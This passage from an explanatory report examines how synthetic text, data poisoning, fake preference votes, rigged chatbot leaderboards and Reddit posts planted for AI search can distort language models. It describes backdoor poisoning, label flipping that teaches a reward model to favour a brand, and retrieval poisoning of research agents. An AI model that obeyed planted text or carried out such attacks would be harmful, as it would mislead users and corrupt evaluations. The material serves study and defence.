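| 1% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 0.09 | About 1,100 |

At 1%, a model with 10,000 examples would have an ordinary error of 0.01, and the synthetic data would add only a hundredth of that. The limit also depends on *c*², so good synthetic data does much less harm than bad.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a small version of GPT-2 on AI-written children's stories mixed with another model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the model's improvement as it trained on more text. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, or at least become very slow, but the experiment did not go far enough to show this.

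### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. For some papers, collapse required error to grow without limit, while others counted any increase in error. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treated collapse as a change in how fast models improve with more data. Other definitions concerned the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones.

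Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed model collapse. In the graph, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the graph was more consistent with collapse having been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers keep old data, improve their filters and train each new model on more text. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions. The researchers expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. Two of the four also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral, but their argument about old data is sound.

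They estimate that, in a simple model with replacement, the number of rounds before all variety disappears is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For data on the scale of the web, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare items, however, disappear much sooner, and with replacement they can't return. A fact that appears once in a data set of a million items has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next million, and the chance is about the same for a data set of a trillion.

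It was still unclear in 2026 how much human text is needed to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data does not stop collapse. This seems to conflict with the mild decline that Shumailov and colleagues saw when they kept 10% of the original data, but their experiment covered too few generations to show whether 10% would be enough in the long run.

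### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers who add synthetic text on purpose can control its source, its quality and its share of the total. The largest controlled comparison here is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, in which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from an unfiltered English web crawl. A language model produced the synthetic text by rephrasing crawled pages or writing new "textbooks" on topics taken from them.

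The researchers measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token, on text from other sources:

| Training text | Result, compared with the crawl alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds crawl | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third crawl | Worse |
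| One-third textbooks, two-thirds crawl | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The same share of synthetic text can help or hurt a model trained on it, depending on its kind. A rephrased page keeps much of the information in the human original, with tidier wording. A textbook that a model writes from a few keywords can contain only what it learned in training, including the model's mistakes.

Kang and colleagues estimated that the best share of rephrased text is about 30%. This figure is approximate because they tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between in their detailed search, and 33% in their main comparison. Rephrased text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better for training than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's and was sometimes worse.

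The speed-up may be smaller for developers who already filter their data, because rephrasing cleans up messy pages and the study compared rephrased text with an uncleaned crawl. The study also covers only one generation, so it doesn't measure what happens when models trained on rephrased text rephrase the next crawl.

Synthetic text could also inflate test scores if the model that writes it has memorised the test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked for this by looking for ten-word sequences that rephrased documents shared with test questions. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) contained one. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain much of the benefit of rephrasing, although this check would miss a reworded question.

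### Text that arrives from social media

Unlabelled AI text on social media has none of these controls, and no one chose what share of the text is synthetic. A developer who collects a thread doesn't know which comments a model wrote, whether one operator produced fifty of them, or whether the facts are right.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, tested how well AI comments could stand in for human ones. They had 35 language models write comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from before ChatGPT, then compared these with the real comments. A single model repeated itself and missed whole topics. Using up to about 15 models per video and giving each an angle, such as humour or a technical comparison, made the comments more varied, but still less varied than the human ones. The angles came from the human comments, so a bot operator without human comments to draw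 on might do worse.

The AI comments also passed the kind of filtering developers use for pretraining. This is useful for people who want to make training data, but it also means that ordinary quality filters probably won't keep bot comments out of it.

Popular human posts may be poor training material too. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took tweets from 2021 to 2023 and made two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. The "junk" set contained short tweets with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained long tweets with none. They gave four existing models further training on these sets, followed by a short course in following instructions. Scores for one of the models, Llama 3 8B, are out of 100:

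| Further training | School science questions, with reasoning | Finding information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Control tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Half control, half junk | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Junk tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The junk-trained model scored 20 points lower than the original model on the science questions. Training on the control tweets alone lowered the score by 5 points, so only about 15 points can be attributed to the difference between the sets. Most of the junk-trained model's wrong answers included no reasoning. More instruction training helped somewhat, but even the best repair left a gap of 17.3 points.

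Short tweets might just teach a model to give short answers. To test this, Xing and colleagues also selected tweets by length alone and by popularity alone. On the science questions, the gap between junk and control was 10.0 points when tweets were selected by length and 16.6 when they were selected by popularity. On long texts, length mattered more. Popular tweets seem to do harm for reasons other than their length, although the study doesn't establish what those reasons are.

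The effect on a normal pretraining run is probably much smaller. Xing and colleagues gave the models only tweets in the last stage of training, whereas a developer would mix tweets with far more text of other kinds. When they instead used a language model to pick out sensational or superficial tweets, a model trained on a mix with 80% junk did no worse on the science questions than the control. They also did not select any tweets for being AI-written, and most date from before chatbots were common, so the study is evidence about the effects of chasing engagement rather than of synthetic text.

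### Measuring harm in a deployed model

Harm to a model is a counterfactual, like the distortion of a vote count. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparison with a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The corresponding measure is

harm = error with the synthetic text − error with the same amount of human text

To estimate this, a developer would train two models in the same way, but replace the suspected AI text in the second model's training set with human text on similar subjects. A third model, trained with the AI text removed and not replaced, would also be useful, since extra human text may not be available. If the first model performed worse than the second but the same as the third, the AI text would be a poor substitute for human writing but would have done no damage.

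No study seems to have compared models trained on real web crawls that differ only in their share of AI text. The main obstacle is telling AI text from human text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that studies of model collapse describe how it develops but give no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Suppose 24% of a crawl is AI text and a detector catches 60% of it. After the developer removes what the detector flags, about 11% of the "clean" crawl is still AI text, ignoring false positives. Comparing models trained on the original and filtered crawls would then understate the harm. False positives could also distort the comparison, because a detector that removes human-written pages on certain subjects would make the filtered model worse at those subjects.

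The test text must also be written by humans. A model trained on chatbot prose will be good at predicting chatbot prose, so a test set drawn from the current web could make a contaminated model look like an improvement. Text from before late 2022 avoids this problem but can't test knowledge of newer events.

Average scores also hide the damage that researchers most expect. If 2% of test questions concern rare subjects and accuracy on those falls from 60% to 30%, the overall score drops by only 0.6 points. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) found that models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic text improve in three phases, which it links to how models learn common and rare knowledge. A good test would therefore score rare subjects separately, measure how much answers vary when the same open question is asked many times, and check for bias. To separate the effect of synthetic text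 on bias from that of repetition, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) usefully compares repeated training on synthetic biographies with repeated training on the original human ones.

Training several large models for one experiment would be very expensive, so a developer could instead train small models on data with different shares of AI-generated text and extrapolate. Kang and colleagues used models of up to 2 billion parameters to predict the loss of 3-billion-parameter models to within about 0.3%. Predictions are much less certain for models a hundred times larger, and even an accurate forecast of average loss could fail to show that rare facts had disappeared.

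Outsiders have even less evidence. They can compare how well successive versions of a chatbot handle rare subjects, or how varied their answers are, but the developer may have changed the filters, the model's size and the later training that shapes its answers all at once. A decline therefore wouldn't show that AI text was the cause.

Newer models have steadily improved, which counts against the prediction that they would soon become useless but doesn't show that AI text is harmless. Suppose better methods and more computing power would have cut a new model's errors by 30%, but AI text in its training set raised the remaining errors by 5%. The model would still make 26.5% fewer errors than the old one, and its users would have no way of knowing that it could have been better.

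## What fake votes and ratings do to models that learn from them

Developers also use votes and ratings as human judgements of quality, so fake votes can change a model even if people wrote every word it learned from. Votes reach models in three main ways. Developers use them to choose text for training sets and to label which of two answers people prefer, and votes also affect chatbots already in use through feedback buttons, public leaderboards and web searches.

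### Votes that select training text

OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, by following links from Reddit. It kept a page only if the post linking to it had at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). OpenAI took this score as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or funny. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents.

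Reddit gives every new post one point, so two more votes were enough to reach the three-point threshold for including a page in WebText. Fake votes changed the selection only near that threshold, because a page with 500 real votes would have qualified anyway. If fake votes had lifted 80,000 of the 8 million pages over the threshold, they would have added 1% of the training set, however common they were on Reddit. Outsiders can't check how many pages were added this way because OpenAI did not release WebText.

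A small number of pages can still affect a model if someone wrote them to plant a particular behaviour, a practice researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents they needed hardly changed as the models and training sets grew, so the planted share could be about 43 times smaller in the largest training set than in the smallest.

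These were backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Ordinary text doesn't contradict a made-up trigger, whereas a false claim about a well-known product competes with everything else written about it. Changing a model's general opinions probably takes more documents.

### Votes as preference labels

After pretraining, developers teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. One common method is to collect pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one, and fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula:

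chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the one with more votes is labeled as preferred. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset relies on pairs in which the newer comment has the higher score.

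That rule accounts for age but not for fake votes. If an older comment has 9 votes and a newer one has 6, the dataset leaves the pair out. Four fake votes for the newer comment would put it ahead, and the pair would enter the dataset with a false label. If a developer kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's votes, it would take twelve fake votes instead of four.

In a dataset without the age rule, the same four votes would flip a label. The effect of flipped labels depends a lot on whether they favour the same thing. For example, suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 pairs of answers. In 800 pairs, the answers differ only in accuracy, and real voters choose the accurate one 80% of the time. In the other 200, the answers differ only in whether they recommend Zest, a fictional vitamin brand, and real voters choose each kind equally often. Fake votes then flip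 50 labels.

| Labels | Accurate answer wins | Zest answer wins | Score for accuracy | Score for naming Zest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 640 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 50 random flips, on average | 616 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 50 flips that all favour Zest | 640 of 800 | 150 of 200 | 1.39 | 1.10 |

Each score is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. Random flips weaken the preference for accuracy but would reverse it only if they affected more than half of the labels. One-sided flips teach the model that people like answers naming Zest. The model's predicted chance that an inaccurate answer naming Zest will beat an accurate one that doesn't rises from 20% to 43%. If two answers are equally accurate, the model will always score the one that names Zest higher, so training will push the chatbot to mention Zest whenever it can.

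Collecting more pairs would reduce the noise from random flips but would not remove the Zest bonus if the share of fakes stayed the same. An audit that only counted wrong labels would find 5% in both cases.

Bought votes are more likely to be one-sided than random, because customers pay to promote something. Votes for rival brands might partly cancel out, but a reward model could still learn to favour whatever the brands' posts had in common, such as a sales pitch.

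### Experiments with poisoned preferences

PoisonBench, a set of tests from 2024, measures how much poisoned preference data changes a model. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the effect had a log-linear relationship with the poisoned share of the data. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, raising the share of poisoned pairs from 0.1% to 1% increases the effect as much as raising it from 1% to 10%.

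*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a weaker effect. The researchers trained a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In 10% of the pairs, the favoured answer was negative about AI when the subject came up. They concluded that this preference carried over only partly to the chatbot's answers to new questions. One possible reason is that this training teaches a model to rank one answer above another without necessarily making it likely to write that answer.

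The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots give the public a more direct way to influence training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and these votes. The changes included invented facts, less secure code and false financial news. Hillel and colleagues conclude that preference training can alter both a model's style and what it treats as true.

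The experiment shows that this is possible, not that it has happened to a commercial chatbot. A company with millions of users can limit how much one person's votes count, and other people's votes would dilute them. Dilution probably helps least with obscure subjects, where nobody else votes. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops ways to calculate the worst damage an attacker could do. It warns that poisoned feedback could make a reward model favour particular political bodies or unscientific views.

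### Rigged leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these votes into a single score for each model.

The votes also influence model development. LMArena told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, allows developers to test unreleased models on the site. Arena gives them the results, along with conversation data to help them improve the models.

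Arena may share a model's results after as few as 1,000 votes. If the model had won half of 1,000 votes, adding 50 fake wins would raise its score by roughly 17 points on Arena's scale, which could decide which of two similar versions a company releases.

Three studies have simulated rigged votes using records of past ones. The newest is *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Voters see the models' names only after voting, but in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could recognise a chosen model by its answers with more than 95% accuracy. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes between two other models can also help the chosen model, because the scores depend on one another. For example, if one model's score rises,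 a model that has often beaten it looks stronger.

| Study | Real votes in the simulation | Effect of rigged votes |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 163 to 3,125 votes moved a top-five model by one place |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 votes raised a model by about 10 places in ideal conditions |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Under 2% extra votes raised many models by 2 or 3 places, and up to 10% raised some by as many as 20 |

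Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight such moves among their top five models took more. The vote counts leave out the questions an attacker would have to ask before the chosen model appeared. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 questions, which would give the operator many chances to notice the attack.

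Size gives a leaderboard some protection, because Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in line with the number of real ones. Two percent of the votes is 2,000 on a specialised leaderboard with 100,000 votes, but over 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million. Fleisig and colleagues also raised some models by up to 15 places without any dishonest votes, by adding questions in a language those models handled well. A check for fake votes would miss this kind of manipulation.

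None of the researchers tried to rig the live site, and the main results in *Leaderboard Hacking* assume that the attacker can identify the models. The site's operators wrote in a note in the study by Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users, and they were adding logins and CAPTCHA tests.

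The operators' note is only weak evidence that nobody had tried rigging, since successful attempts might go unnoticed. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discarded votes for unlikely winners. Their best rigging methods still gained 6 or 7 places at the filter's strictest setting, compared with 9 or 10 at its loosest. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can audit the results, but it doesn't explain in its policy how it deals with fake votes.

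Arena has also answered critics of how it treats honest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, argued that private testing gave some developers an advantage. Arena replied that the advantage was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. It also rejected a claim that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%, because the experiment behind the claim used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge.

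### When real voters reward the wrong thing

A model can also learn an unwanted trait from honest votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta's public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for review and changed its rules.

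Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, voters preferred an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake tin was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it competes with free public votes, and many of the disagreements may have been matters of taste.

These cases make the effect of fake votes harder to isolate. A developer who finds that a reward model gives higher scores to responses with emoji can't tell from those scores whether real people like emoji or fake accounts voted for them. Removing every fake vote would restore the real voters' preferences, including their mistakes.

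### Posts planted for chatbots to quote

Chatbots that search the web can repeat a planted post within hours, without retraining. Reddit is an obvious target because it is among the sources these chatbots cite most often, and OpenAI and Google pay for access to its forums. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing by brands that want ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them.

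The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in May 2026. They said that companies were using the forum to influence AI search engines (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban also stopped new posts from people with sincere questions about those treatments, a harm that a count of fake posts would leave out.

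One planted comment can affect many answers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studied AI agents that run many searches to answer one question. Some pages, such as a popular Reddit thread about cancelling a subscription, turn up repeatedly in these searches, so a comment there may reach people who asked very different questions. Koebler later quoted researchers who found that 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could make agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently".

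The marketing-software company OtterlyAI set up four Reddit communities, planted posts in them, and added artificial engagement over 60 days. Tousseyn (2026), in *Reddit GEO in 2026*, reports that the 240 posts drew 474 citations from AI tools, about two each. Reddit then removed all four communities for content manipulation, and the citations disappeared.

The 474 citations show that chatbots used the posts, but the posts' wording or subject may have been enough to get them cited without the fake engagement. The citations also don't show how many people read the answers or believed them. OtterlyAI sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so it has an interest in showing that brands can gain visibility there.

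Deleting a post can keep a chatbot from finding it, but it doesn't undo the post's effect on a model that has already trained on it. Deletion therefore works better against live retrieval than against the other routes.

In July 2026, Reddit announced that it was using language models to look for planted conversations (Vivek, *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands*, 2026). The new system checks for suspicious signs when someone creates an account and for covert promotion by groups of accounts (CFi.CN, *Reddit用AI严打营销垃圾 每日捕获2.5万帖*, 2026). ReachLLM, an agency that helps brands get cited by AI, had some of its content removed. Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. This is more informative than its count of nearly 2 million fake votes removed a day (MediaPost, *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race*, 2026), but exposure to the spam Reddit recognises could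 fall while better-disguised posts became more common.

X supplies live posts to the chatbot Grok, which has the same owner. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX called this access a "competitive differentiator" and said that about 350 million posts a day give Grok "freshness, relevance, and contextual awareness". Social Media Today, which quoted the filing, doubted that this was much of a selling point, given concerns about bots and political influence operations on X.

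Live posts can tell a chatbot about events too recent to be in its training data. But bots can post about those events just as quickly, and the account total in the same company's prospectus includes bots. Fast retrieval also leaves less time to remove fakes, so a chatbot that judged posts by their likes within the first hour would probably count some likes that X later deletes.

### What nobody has measured

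There is no public estimate of how much synthetic engagement is in the preference data developers use now, and companies seldom disclose where their labels come from. Many labels come from paid workers or other AI models, and fake votes on a public site can't directly change those labels. If a company uses few public votes, even widespread vote fraud might hardly affect its models.

Datasets built from Reddit scores also can't show what fake votes do to models trained on them. They contain vote totals but not the accounts that cast the votes, so outsiders can't identify suspicious votes and recalculate the labels. Reddit's removal figures are of little help because they leave out fakes that weren't removed.

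Other basic figures are missing. The leaderboard studies estimate how many votes an attacker would need, not how many fake votes Arena has received. The retrieval studies show that planted text can change an answer, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in ordinary use.

A platform could measure part of the effect of fake votes on preference data. Reddit, for example, could build one set of preference labels from all votes, including the fakes it later removed, and another from only the votes it kept. Comparing the two sets would give the share of labels that the known fakes changed. A developer could then train a reward model on each set and compare the two models' scores for answers that mention a brand, take a political side or use a particular style. This would still miss the effects of fakes that Reddit never caught and of real votes that the fakes attracted.
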